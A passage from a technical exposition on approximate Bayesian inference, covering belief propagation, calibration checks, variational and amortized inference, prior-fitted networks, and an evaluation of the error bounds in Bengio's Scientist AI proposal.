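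The error introduced by the loops depends on how strongly neighbours influence each other. Wainwright illustrated this on a grid of 100 nodes, the size of the small pixel image, by raising the strength with which neighbours favour agreement from 0 to 2. Ordinary belief propagation changes abruptly at a certain strength, and beyond it the marginals become substantially worse. One reason for this instability is that more than one set of messages can satisfy the update equations. Wainwright proved that the exact marginals, by contrast, change only by a correspondingly small amount when the model's parameters change slightly.

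A reweighted version of the algorithm adjusts each link's contribution according to how often the link appears in randomly chosen trees that cover the graph. It has a single solution, and Wainwright showed it staying stable over the whole range of strengths. But it can still be inaccurate. In the triangle whose pairs prefer to differ, it gives a 99.9% probability that a pair differs, even further from the correct 67% than the original algorithm's answer.

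### Checking an approximation when the model is known

On a model as small as these, the inspector can simply calculate the right answer and compare. On a larger one she can use the model to make up test cases whose answers she knows. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, turned this idea into a standard procedure:

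1. Draw a "true" value of the unknown from the prior.
2. Simulate evidence from that value.
3. Run the inference algorithm on the simulated evidence and collect, say, 100 draws from its answer.
4. Count how many draws fall below the true value.
5. Repeat with new true values, and plot the counts.

If inference is exact, the true value is another draw from the same posterior, so every count from 0 to 100 is equally likely and the plot is flat. If the computed posteriors are too narrow, the true value falls at either end too often and the plot is U-shaped. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a tilt means they are biased. Talts and colleagues used 10,000 simulated datasets to test an automatic variational method on a simple linear regression. Its estimates of the regression slope were far too low, while a good sampling method passed.

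The procedure takes a lot of computation because it repeats the whole inference for every simulated dataset, and it checks only one number at a time. In the triangle whose pairs tend to differ, it would find no error in belief propagation when checking A, B and C separately. To catch the error, the inspector would have to think of testing whether A and B differ.

Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, also pointed out that the usual version of the check could never detect an algorithm that ignores the evidence and returns the prior. Similarly, a doctor who ignores the test result and tells every patient that the chance of illness is 1% is perfectly calibrated if 1% of those patients are ill. They fixed this by also ranking quantities that involve the evidence, especially how probable each draw makes the observed data. If an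 algorithm ignores the evidence, the true values explain the data better than its draws do, so the plot is no longer flat.

A flat plot still describes an average over everything the prior allows. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes that even exact Bayesian inference is calibrated only in this average sense, and not for any single true value. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) showed that the average can hide errors when an algorithm fails only in a small region, or when its estimates are too high in one region and too low in another, so that the errors cancel. They proposed testing around the observed evidence. The inspector draws "true" values from the computed posterior instead of the prior, simulates further data from each, and reruns the inference on the old and new data together. In a model of 50 groups with five observations each, this exposed a fault that the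 original check missed even with many repetitions.

The new check needs draws from the same computed posterior that is in doubt. Säilynoja and colleagues consider it very unlikely that biased inference would stay consistent once more data come in. A stuck chain could be an exception, because if every run stays in the peak around 0, the chain behaves exactly like correct inference for a model whose prior rules out the other peak, and its counts will be uniform. Säilynoja and colleagues also warn that R̂ can miss bias in very long chains when the posterior is shaped like a funnel, and that such statistics don't give the direction or size of an error.

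*Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao et al., 2018) proposes a test for variational inference that needs less computation and works on a single dataset. The test draws states from the approximation q and computes the ratio weight/q for each. If q is too narrow, an occasional draw from its edges has an enormous ratio. Fitting a curve to the largest ratios gives k̂, an estimate of how heavy their tail is. Below 0.5 the approximation is close, between 0.5 and 0.7 it is usable, and above 0.7 it is unreliable. For the mean-field approximation with variances of 0.19, the theoretical value of k is exactly 0.9, the same as the correlation, so the test should show that the approximation is unreliable.

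Variational inference took minutes on data with 7,129 genetic features from 72 leukaemia samples, while sampling took hours, but the variational result had a k̂ of 9.8. Yao and colleagues also tried a standard model of treatment effects in eight schools. The algorithm overstated the variance of all eight effects, and k̂ was 1.00. When they rewrote the model in a mathematically equivalent form, k̂ fell to 0.64 and the answers were much closer to the truth. Both versions implied the same beliefs, so knowing those beliefs would not have been enough to predict what the algorithm computed.

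k̂ is computed only from q's draws, so it can miss errors in regions where q rarely or never draws. In the example with peaks of 70% and 30%, an approximation that fits the larger peak perfectly has the same ratio at every draw. The ratios have no tail, so the test gives a perfect score of 0 even though the approximation misses the smaller peak. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this with a similar example and suggest starting the algorithm from several widely spread points. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024), which estimates distances to exploding stars, did not find k̂ effective for judging its approximations, at least when the aim was a single best estimate of the distance.

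### An expensive reference run

Neither kind of check shows how inaccurate the faster methods are on a neural network. In a *Bayesian neural network*, the unknowns are the network's weights and the evidence is its training data. Its prediction is the average of the predictions of many networks drawn from the posterior, rather than the output of one trained network. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to approximate that posterior as closely as they could, however much computation it took, and to compare faster methods with the result.

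They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a relative of the Metropolis algorithm. HMC generates each proposal by simulating a particle that slides across the surface of the posterior, so a proposal can be far from the current point and still have a good chance of acceptance. Their main test was a 20-layer network that sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. They trained on 40,960 images, spread the work over 512 of Google's specialised processors, and ran three chains. Each draw took 70,248 small simulation steps, and each step used the whole training set. After discarding the first 50 draws of each chain, they kept 720 in total. The computation equalled more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

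The table compares some of the methods that need less computation with this reference. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method's most probable class matches the reference's. Distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the method's class probabilities and the reference's, averaged over the images. For HMC, both figures compare one chain with the other two combined.

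| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Distance | Accuracy on corrupted images | Agreement on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (reference) | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Cheap sampling, closest variant | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| Cheap sampling, basic variant | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| 50 separately trained networks, averaged | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
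| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |

The sampling methods that take less compute estimate each step from a small batch of data and skip the acceptance test, which biases them. The best of them still matched the reference's accuracy almost exactly, but it chose a different class from the reference for about 7% of the images. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a method has computed the model's implied beliefs. Some of that 7% is noise in the reference, whose own chains differed from each other on 6% of the images. Averaging separately trained networks, which many people did not regard as Bayesian, came closer to the reference than mean-field inference did.

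On images corrupted by blur, noise and similar damage, the reference method, which approximated the model's beliefs most closely, was the least accurate. It scored 70.9%, about the same as a single ordinary network and well below the methods that need less computation. A closer approximation can therefore make predictions worse when the model is a poor guide to new conditions.

The HMC reference is itself a computed belief. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, so the chains largely agreed on predictions. But R̂ was very large for some individual weights, which shows that the chains were exploring different parts of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues say that no one can be sure such a method has converged, because regions it never found might hold most of the probability. They also call HMC impractical for most realistic uses.

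Their results bear on a dispute about whether the models or the approximations were at fault. Other researchers had found that artificially sharpening the posterior made Bayesian neural networks predict better, and some suspected that the priors were bad. Izmailov and colleagues traced most of this effect to training on randomly altered copies of the images. Odgers and colleagues later showed that in linear regression the effect can arise from mean-field inference alone, even when the prior and the noise are exactly right, because sharpening offsets the excess uncertainty that mean-field inference gives about familiar inputs.

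That explanation may not carry over to deep networks. In the 2021 experiment, mean-field inference made more confident predictions than HMC on ordinary test images, whereas the regression theorem would suggest less confident ones. The two results do not contradict each other, because they concern different models and different measures of uncertainty. But an inspector who knows that a deep network uses mean-field inference cannot tell from the theorem whether its predictions will be overconfident or underconfident.

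## Neural networks trained to do the inference

Sampling, variational inference and belief propagation start over when new evidence arrives. That may not matter for a single scientific dataset, but it does for a self-driving car, which gets new evidence many times a second. *Amortized inference* does most of the computation in advance. The programmer trains a neural network on invented cases whose answers she knows, and the network then maps the evidence in any new case straight to an approximate posterior. The name comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over time. Here, the computation used for training is spread over all the later cases.

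*Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training procedure, which needs only a model that the programmer can simulate.

1. Draw values for the hidden quantities from the prior.
2. Simulate evidence from those values.
3. Give the network the evidence and have it output a distribution q over the hidden quantities.
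4. Compute the loss, which is −log q at the values drawn in step 1, and adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce it.
5. Repeat with fresh draws, often millions of times.

In the medical case, each training round simulates a patient and a test result. Of the simulated patients who test positive, 15.4% are ill. If the network gives a 90% probability of illness after a positive test, its average loss on those patients is 0.154 × (−log 0.9) + 0.846 × (−log 0.1), or about 1.96. An answer of 15.4% gives the lowest possible average loss, about 0.43. Training therefore pushes the network towards the implied belief, although nobody applies Bayes' rule. The difference between the two losses, about 1.53, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the implied belief to the 90% answer.

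This divergence is the reverse of the one in ordinary variational inference, and it leads to different mistakes. For the earlier posterior, with a 70% peak around 0 and a 30% peak around 20, variational inference with a single normal distribution settles on one peak. A network that ignored the smaller peak would have an enormous loss in 30% of simulated cases like this one. If the network can output only one normal distribution, it does best by matching the mean and variance of the whole posterior, which are 6 and 85. That distribution gives a 33% probability that the number exceeds 10, close to the correct 30%, but its most probable value is 6, which the model makes extremely unlikely.

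The loss is an average over evidence that the model generates. Evidence that turns up once in a million simulations contributes almost nothing to that average, so the network may be inaccurate on such evidence even when its average loss is low.

### Two sources of error

A *variational autoencoder* is a pair of networks. The decoder turns a short list of hidden numbers, z, into a distribution over images, x. Together with a prior on z, it makes up the model. The encoder does the amortized inference, taking an image and returning an approximate posterior q(z | x). Training adjusts both networks to raise the following objective, averaged over real images:

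L[q] = average over q(z | x) of (log p(x, z) − log q(z | x)) = log p(x) − divergence from q(z | x) to p(z | x)

This is the earlier variational identity with p(x), the probability of the image, in place of Z. The objective falls short of log p(x) by the divergence, and Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split that shortfall in two. Write q* for the member of the chosen family that is best for one particular image. Then

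log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])

The first bracket is the family gap, which they call the *approximation gap*. It remains even if the search finds the best member of the family. The second is the *amortization gap*, which arises because one network handles every image and may not find the best member for this one.

For the two-variable normal posterior with correlation 0.9, the best mean-field approximation has variances of 0.19. Its divergence from the posterior, which is the family gap, is 0.83 nats (one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability). If an encoder's output matches this approximation except that the mean of x is 0.5 instead of 0, the divergence rises by 0.66 nats, which is the amortization gap.

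To measure the gaps in trained autoencoders, Cremer and colleagues froze both networks and optimised the mean and variance of q separately for each image. They estimated log p(x) with a slow sampling method that did not use the encoder. The average gaps on training images with mean-field normal approximations, in nats, were as follows:

| Images | Family gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
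| Items of clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Small photographs, simplified to three bits per pixel | 14.75 | 37.47 |

A more flexible family cut the family gap on the photographs to 1.60, but the amortization gap rose to 42.12, so the total gap fell only from about 52 to 44. These networks were tiny by current standards, and the photograph figures come from only 100 images, so the numbers are of historical interest. But the results corrected a common assumption of the time, that the simple shape of the approximation was the main problem.

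The two gaps call for different remedies. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) recommends a richer family of distributions for the first. For the second, the amortization gap, it recommends case-by-case optimisation, which can start from the network's answer. A larger encoder also reduced the amortization gap, from 4.22 to 3.09 on the clothing images. However, Cremer and colleagues found that encoders overfit their training images more than decoders did, and *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argued for restricting the encoder, because one that is too expressive hurts performance on new images.

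An inspector can measure the amortization gap for any case by running the slow search and comparing the two values of L. Only the family gap requires log p(x), which is usually infeasible to compute.

### Leaving out the hidden quantities

An autoencoder's encoder still returns a distribution over hidden quantities. Someone who has to make a prediction must then average over that distribution, which can be a very large calculation in itself. Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, illustrated this with a view of ten people through haze. Each person has five yes-or-no attributes that the viewer can't make out, such as details of clothing, and could be any of 100 people in a database. The uncertainties are linked, because friends stand together and people dress to suit the company. If only 1% of the combinations are compatible, that still leaves

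0.01 × (2⁵ × 100)¹⁰ ≈ 10³³

plausible interpretations h. The probability of some outcome y is a sum over all of them:

P(y | x) = Σ_h P(y | h) P(h | x)

A mean-field approximation ignores the links between people, and a sampler can visit only a tiny fraction of the interpretations. Bengio acknowledged that a few samples might be enough if most interpretations led to the same y, but he did not want to rely on that.

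He proposed skipping the sum. Suppose a network f maps x to the parameters of a good approximate posterior, and a second network g maps those parameters directly to a prediction. The quantities passed from f to g need not describe a posterior, so the programmer might as well train the combined network g(f(x)) to predict y from examples of x and y. This will succeed if some computationally feasible function from x to P(y | x) exists, even though computing P(y | x) by way of h is infeasible.

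As Bengio acknowledged, an ordinary predictor of this kind lacks some advantages of a probabilistic model. It predicts a fixed set of outputs from a fixed set of inputs, while a model of the scene can infer any variable from whatever evidence is available. His solution was to train a family of networks with shared weights to predict any subset of the variables from any other.

The answers may then contradict one another. A network trained this way on the medical case might estimate that 1% of people are ill and 90% of ill people test positive, but also that 5.85% of people test positive and 20% of those are ill. The first two estimates imply that the probability of being both ill and positive is 0.9%, while the other two imply that it is 1.17%, so no joint distribution fits all four.

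Bengio raised this problem himself and held that the answers stay coherent if the network copies the steps of an inference method for a joint distribution, such as variational inference. The normal example with correlation 0.9 shows that this is not generally true. With neither variable observed, mean-field inference gives x and y a variance of 0.19 each. With y observed, only x is unknown, so the method is exact and gives x a mean of 0.9y and a variance of 0.19. But if y had a variance of 0.19 and x had this distribution given y, the variance of x would be 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.19, or about 0.34, rather than the 0.19 that the method gives when neither variable is observed.

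Bengio concluded that approximate inference would no longer approximate anything, because "it is the definition of the model itself". He welcomed this, since nobody would have to worry that the inference was poor. In such a network, an implied belief can't differ from a computed one, because the model has no beliefs except those the network computes. But this is not much of an improvement for an inspector, because she no longer has a separate model to read.

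### Prior-fitted networks

*Prior-fitted networks* also skip the hidden quantities, but they keep a separate model that defines what the right answer would be. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) train a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on artificial datasets. The prior is a program that draws a task at random and then draws a dataset from that task. The network receives the dataset with some of the answers hidden and predicts them, and its loss is −log of the probability it gave to each correct answer.

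Suppose each task is a coin whose bias is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the network sees seven heads in ten flips. Under this prior, the exact probability of heads on the next flip is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 66.7%. The network can learn to answer 66.7% without producing a distribution over the coin's bias. Müller and colleagues prove that the expected loss equals a constant plus the expected divergence of the network's prediction from the exact one. So if the network can express the exact predictions and training finds the best weights, its answer is exact for every dataset the prior could produce.

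An inspector can still recover something about the bias. She can ask the network for the probability that the next flip is heads, simulate a flip with that probability, add the result to the dataset and repeat. If the predictions are exact, the share of heads after thousands of flips is a draw from the posterior over the bias. If they are only approximate, an error at one step changes the dataset for all later steps. No number of predictions can distinguish two hypotheses that predict the same data.

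Müller and colleagues tested their networks on *Gaussian processes*, priors over functions in which the values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. When the settings of the process are known, exact predictions can be calculated. The network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from these, and training on more datasets brought them closer still. When the settings are unknown, no formula gives the exact prediction, but the loss still ranks methods by how close they come to it. The network came closer than both standard approximations. It was more than 200 times faster than one of them and between 1,000 and 8,000 times faster than the other, a sampling method.

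How a single pass can do this became clearer with Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*. They show that each layer of a transformer can carry out one step of an iterative calculation of the mean and variance. Suppose a function value has prior mean 0 and variance 1, and someone measures it as 2 with a noise variance of 0.25. The exact posterior mean is 2 / 1.25 = 1.6. Starting from u = 0, each layer can apply the rule

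u ← u + 0.4 × (2 − u − 0.25u)

which gives 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, halving the error every time. In general the error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. The last part of the network turns the mean and variance into probabilities for a row of bins.

The step size of 0.4 is fixed in the weights, which causes problems with larger datasets. If ten separate measurements all give 2, the ten corrections add up and the same rule produces 8, then −16.8, with larger errors at each further step. A network can prevent this by normalizing its attention, so that the total weight on the data stays the same however many rows there are. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, networks without normalization failed on datasets larger than those in training, while normalized ones remained stable. The normalized networks' errors still grew with dataset size, but adding layers reduced them.

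Kang and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Experiments suggest that training often comes close. *Universal priors* (2026) found that a trained transformer's predictions were remarkably close to the exact Bayesian answer for priors simple enough to calculate. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that the approximation became harder with more dimensions and more components in the prior. On house prices in Sacramento, Kang and colleagues' network closely matched an ordinary Gaussian process except in areas with no nearby sales. Predictions there depend most on the prior, so an inspector who used the prior to anticipate the network's predictions would be least successful in those areas.

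The networks now in use have much more complicated priors. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), released in September, makes predictions from tables of up to a million rows, compared with 1,000 for the first version. In the company's own tests, it ranked first overall on seven collections of benchmarks, but carefully tuned conventional networks still did better on very large tables and on data with grouped or time-ordered splits. A grouped split might, for example, require predictions for a hospital that doesn't appear in the training rows. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, it matched its best competitor on both kinds of split.

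Among other changes, Prior Labs adjusted the program that generates artificial tables to include more grouped data. An inspector with access to that program could read which kinds of table it produces. But to learn what it implies about a particular real table, she would have to average over all the ways the program could have produced that table, which is infeasible. The benchmarks don't show this either, because they compare predictions with real outcomes, not with the beliefs the prior implies. A high rank may mean that the prior suits the data, that the network approximates the prior well, or that the network departs from it in a helpful way.

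### Small average errors and a wrong long-run answer

Scientists who study the hidden quantities themselves can't leave them out, and a single network often infers them poorly when there are many. Stevenson and colleagues tested this with a psychological model of how people make decisions despite distracting information. They trained a network to infer the characteristics of a population from the simulated responses of 500 participants. Its 95% intervals contained the true values 94% to 99% of the time, but its estimates of how much participants vary stayed close to the prior. Those estimates were off by 0.5 to 1.0 prior standard deviations, and ignoring the data entirely would give an error of about 1.0.

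Stevenson and colleagues' alternative combines neural networks with *Gibbs sampling*, a relative of the Metropolis algorithm that divides the unknowns into blocks and redraws one block at a time, given the current values of the others. One pass through all the blocks is a *sweep*. They train networks to redraw the difficult blocks and use ordinary updates for the rest. The method is only partly amortized, since each new dataset still needs its own chain. It has no acceptance test, so nothing corrects a network's errors as the chain runs.

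To bound the resulting error, they compare each network's distribution for its block with the exact one, given the same values of the other blocks. Let D be the sum of these divergences over all the blocks that networks handle, averaged over the exact posterior for the observed data. If the chain starts from a draw from the exact posterior and runs for t sweeps, the probability it gives to any event differs from the correct probability by at most

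min(1, √(tD/2))

With D = 0.0002, the bound is 0.1 after 100 sweeps. After 10,000 sweeps it is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The theorem also assumes that the chain starts with a draw from the exact posterior, which a scientist who needs the chain doesn't have. The training loss doesn't measure D, because the loss averages over simulated cases, while D averages over the posterior for one real dataset. That posterior may be concentrated where the networks are inaccurate.

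Stevenson and colleagues prove that even a small D gives no protection in the long run, using an example with two yes-or-no unknowns, A and B. In one version, the exact posterior is as follows.

| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 98.04% | 0.98% |
| A = 1 | 0.0001% | 0.98% |

A network redraws A, and an exact update redraws B. The network is perfect when B is 0. When B is 1, it should draw each value of A half the time, but it draws A = 1 with probability 99.99%. D is still just 0.077, because the posterior probability that B is 1 is only about 2%.

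From B = 0, the chain moves to B = 1 about once every 100 sweeps. An exact sampler would then stay at B = 1 for two sweeps on average. With the network, the chain stays for about 5,000 sweeps, because the network almost always sets A to 1 there, and the exact update for B then gives B = 1 with probability 99.99%. In the long run, the chain spends 98% of its time at B = 1, which has a posterior probability of 2%.

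A stronger, general theorem shows that for any positive δ there is a posterior and a sampler of this type with D below δ and a long-run error above 1 − δ. The flawed chain and its exact counterpart each settle into a single long-run distribution, so the error does not come from a chain getting stuck. Several long runs of the flawed chain would agree with one another, R̂ would be close to 1, and extra sweeps would only make the wrong answer more precise.

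Stevenson and colleagues say that such errors caused less concern on real data and that longer training can reduce them. In a model of mathematics scores from 256,416 pupils, they trained a classifier to tell their method's draws from those of an exact Gibbs sampler. The classifier was right 50.8% of the time, little better than guessing, when it saw only the parameters that describe the whole population, and 76.4% of the time when the parameters for individual schools and countries were included. In a model of bicycle hire in New York, a similar classifier was right 62% of the time for the shared parameters and every time for the full set, which they attribute to a small but consistent bias in one group of local parameters. Someone interested only in the population could probably accept both results.

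Other researchers treat the network's draws as proposals and keep an acceptance test, which restores the correct long-run distribution. But the test must compare the weights of the old and new states, and models like the psychological one have no available formula for those weights.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes amortized inference on a far larger scale. Its *Scientist AI* would explain observations and answer questions instead of pursuing goals. People could use it to speed up research, check actions that other AI systems propose, or help design more capable AI safely. Its world model would hold theories, and a separate inference machine, a neural network, would use them to answer questions. An inspector could therefore examine the theories separately from the network, an ability that Bengio's 2013 proposal removed.

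Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* explains the reasoning behind such a design. Each theory gets a prior probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of its description in bits, so a theory whose description is ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less probable. A neural network learns to approximate the posterior over theories given all the available data. People should be able to read many of the theories instead of interpreting the network's activations, because the prior favours short descriptions and training can reward theories that translate easily into ordinary language.

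His central claim is that a larger network and longer training can make the approximation arbitrarily accurate without more observations. Smaller experiments support the direction of this claim. Müller and colleagues' networks improved with more training, and Kang and colleagues' improved with more layers. The overfitting found in encoders in 2018 is less of an objection here, because those encoders were trained on a fixed set of real images, whereas a computer can keep generating new theories to train on while the budget lasts.

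But Bengio's phrase "in principle" leaves open how much computation is enough. The guarantee applies to the best possible weights, and finite training may stop well short of them. The hardness theorems also make it very unlikely that a network of moderate size, however long it is trained, could answer every query about every model to within a fixed error in one pass. The proposal therefore depends on the queries that matter being easier than the worst case. This is plausible for many queries, but nobody has proved it for those about catastrophic harm.

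Bengio divides the errors into three kinds. The network may give slightly wrong probabilities to theories it has found, which more training can correct. It may give too much probability to a false theory, which mostly makes the system too cautious. Or it may miss a highly probable theory altogether. He considers this the really serious danger, because the missing theory could be the one that predicts disaster. Suppose a theory has a 30% probability given the data, but the network gives it a probability of one in a million. A thousand samples from the network will then miss it 99.9% of the time.

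Training on simulated cases would normally expose such an omission. With the two-peaked posterior, for example, the simulator keeps drawing true values from the peak that the network misses. That safeguard is weak here because a simulator that draws random theories, and random data from them, will almost never produce anything like the actual record of human observation, which is the only evidence that matters. The system has to propose theories and score them against that record, and it can correct its probability only for theories that have been proposed.

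Bengio offers several replies. A second, more exploratory generator could propose theories that the main network considers improbable. The system could also read the scientific literature and include every human theory that fits the data, so it would miss only theories that people had also missed. This would be an improvement, but it would help least with unfamiliar dangers, which are a large part of the reason for wanting such a system. The system could also take more samples when it faces a difficult decision, much as the Go-playing program AlphaGo searches ahead from its network's first guess. But the result with A and B shows that if the extra samples come from learned updates without a correction, taking more of them can lead away from the posterior.

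Another objection is that even a close approximation is only as good as the model, as Izmailov and colleagues' experiment with corrupted images showed. Bengio responds by letting theories be computer programs of any length, so that the set of theories is sure to include the best explanation a human could conceive. This makes the model less likely to be wrong, but it also gives the network infinitely many theories to search.

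He would use the training error to put confidence intervals around the network's probabilities. This is reasonable for theories the network has already been trained on. But a theory that neither the network nor the exploratory generator has ever generated adds nothing to the training error, so the interval will be as narrow as if that theory did not exist.

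## How learning fits the parameters to the inference algorithm

In the cases so far, the model came first and the algorithm approximated what it implied. But many models get their parameters from data, and the fitting program often has to run the approximate algorithm at every step. The program adjusts the parameters until the algorithm's output matches the data. If the algorithm makes systematic mistakes, the learned parameters can compensate for them, in which case the parameters no longer have the meanings given in the model's description.

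Some models can be fitted without inference. A hospital with complete records of who was ill and who tested positive can estimate all three percentages in the medical case by counting. Domke (2012), in *Learning Convex Inference of Marginals*, notes that fitting a Bayesian network is usually feasible even when inference in it is not. But in an undirected model, such as the pixel image, every step of the standard fitting method needs marginals. Bayesian networks have a similar problem when some variables never appear in the data, because nobody can count them.

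### Learned scores that offset the algorithm's errors

The standard method looks for the scores that make the data as probable as possible. For each pair of values on each link, the program compares the pair's frequency in the data with its probability under the model, and raises the score if the frequency is higher. On a large grid it can't compute that probability, so it uses a pseudomarginal from an algorithm such as belief propagation instead. Wainwright analysed this shortcut for the reweighted version of belief propagation and similar methods. He showed that it maximises a *surrogate likelihood*:

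θ · μ̂ − B(θ)

θ is the list of log scores, μ̂ is the matching list of frequencies in the data, and B(θ) is a substitute for log Z that a computer can calculate. The derivatives of log Z are the exact marginals μ(θ), while the derivatives of B are the pseudomarginals τ(θ). At the maximum, the derivative of the whole expression is zero, so τ(θ̂) = μ̂, where θ̂ stands for the learned parameters. With unlimited data from a model whose true parameters are θ*, the frequencies equal that model's marginals, and therefore

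τ(θ̂) = μ(θ*)

The approximate algorithm, run on the learned parameters θ̂, returns what exact inference would return on the true parameters θ*. But if the graph has loops, θ̂ generally differs from θ*, and more data does not remove the difference.

In the triangle whose pairs prefer to differ, belief propagation gives a pair a 99% probability of differing, while the exact probability is 67%. Suppose a program has to learn the scores from a very large number of states drawn from that model. For belief propagation, Wainwright gives a formula that needs no search. The score for a pair of values is the pair's frequency divided by the product of the two values' separate frequencies. The pair (yes, no) has a frequency of 1/3, so its score is (1/3) / (½ × ½), or 1.33. The pair (yes, yes) has a frequency of 1/6, so its score is 0.67. Only the ratio matters, so this is the same as scoring 1 for a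 difference and 0.5 for a match. For the reweighted algorithm, the formula also raises each score to a power, which is 2/3 in a triangle, so the score for a match becomes 0.63.

| Algorithm | Parameters | Score for a match | Implied probability that a pair differs | Computed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | true | 0.01 | 66.7% | 99.0% |
| Ordinary | learned | 0.50 | 61.5% | 66.7% |
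| Reweighted | true | 0.01 | 66.7% | 99.9% |
| Reweighted | learned | 0.63 | 58.9% | 66.7% |

Someone who reads the learned score of 0.5 will think the pairs tend slightly to differ, although the true score for a match is fifty times smaller. If she runs exact inference on the learned model, she gets 61.5%, which is neither the correct probability nor the one the system computes. The same data also give different parameters for different algorithms, so a learned score describes the world only in combination with the algorithm that will use it.

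The learned scores also make belief propagation more accurate on evidence that was not in the training data. Suppose new evidence favours "yes" for A by 3 to 1, so the correct probability is 75%. With the true scores, belief propagation returns 50.9%. Each link makes opposite answers more likely, so A's evidence returns to A reversed after three links and nearly cancels the original evidence. With the learned scores, this effect is much weaker and the algorithm returns 73.6%.

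### Why the true parameters can do worse

Wainwright proved a version of this for a common task, recovering a signal from noise. Each node of a graph has a hidden label, 0 or 1, and a number Z drawn from the normal distribution that belongs to that label. The system sees only a noisy version of the number:

Y = αZ + √(1 − α²) × noise

The observation ranges from pure noise at α = 0 to perfect at α = 1. The system estimates Z by averaging two guesses, one for each label, weighted by the labels' computed probabilities.

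With pure noise, the best estimate depends only on the labels' marginals in the model. Suppose the two normal distributions have means of −1 and 1, and label 1 has a true probability of 60% at some node. The best estimate is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the algorithm returns 70% when it runs on the true parameters, the estimate is 0.4. The error in the learned parameters exactly cancels the algorithm's error. Since τ(θ̂) = μ(θ*), the algorithm returns 60% on the learned parameters, and the estimate is the correct 0.2.

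A weak observation then moves the exact and the computed marginals away from the same starting point, and for the methods Wainwright considers, neither can move far if the observation hardly changes the parameters. When the two normal distributions have equal variances, he bounds the system's extra mean squared error, compared with the best possible estimate, as follows:

extra error ≤ (1 − αω)² × (difference between the means)² × average of min(1, L‖γ‖ / √N)

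N is the number of nodes, γ is the change that the observation makes to the parameters, and L limits how differently the exact and computed marginals can respond to such a change. ω is the weight that the best estimate gives to the observation when the label is known. The bound is zero when the observation is pure noise, because γ is then zero, and when the observation is perfect, because αω is then 1. Between these extremes, Wainwright found the bound very pessimistic. An inaccurate marginal does little harm when the observation is nearly perfect, because the system can read the answer from the observation.

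He tested the claim on a grid of 64 nodes in which neighbouring nodes tended to agree. The reweighted algorithm made smaller errors with the learned parameters than with the true ones until α reached about 0.40. Above that, the true parameters did only slightly better.

A second experiment, with 100 trials per setting, showed when this kind of compensation fails. When neighbours influenced each other weakly, ordinary belief propagation, with parameters learned for it by the same formula, did slightly better than the reweighted version, and both were within 1% of the best possible error. When the influence was strong and the observations were noisy, ordinary belief propagation's error was up to 50% above the best possible, and sometimes higher than that of a system that ignored the links. The algorithm still converged, but training guarantees only that one of its solutions reproduces the marginals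 in the data, and new observations can lead it to another. The reweighted version, which has a single solution, avoided this problem.

These results assume that the true model belongs to the family being fitted, and the bound also assumes unlimited data. Under those conditions, they show that a system can get good results with the wrong parameters, but not that an inspector will get the system's answer wrong, since an implied probability of 61.5% and a computed one of 66.7% may well lead to the same decision.

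### A label with the wrong sign

*Structured Learning with Approximate Inference* (Kulesza and Pereira, 2007) gives an example in which approximate inference can reverse the decision itself. The example has four nodes, each with the value +1 or −1. Two *end* nodes are each linked to both *middle* nodes, and the middle nodes are linked to each other. Every link favours agreement so strongly that only two states matter, all nodes at +1 and all nodes at −1. Setting an end node to +1 adds α to the log weight, and setting a middle node to +1 adds β. The all +1 state therefore has a log weight of 2α + 2β and the all −1 state has 0, so exact inference answers +1 whenever α + β is positive.

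The system uses a form of belief propagation that looks for the single most probable state, with a maximum in place of the sum in the update rule. Because agreement is so strong, each message comes down to one number, the log of its support for +1 relative to −1. All the numbers start at zero, and every round applies these rules:

- end to middle: α + the message from the other middle node
- middle to end: β + the message from the other end node + the message from the other middle node
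- middle to middle: β + the messages from both end nodes

After one round, the message from a middle node to an end node is β. After two rounds it is α + 2β, and after five it is 8α + 9β. The graph's loops make the algorithm count both strengths repeatedly, but it counts β slightly more often because of the extra link between the middle nodes. The ratio of β's count to α's settles at about 1.0893, so belief propagation returns +1 only if α + 1.0893β is positive.

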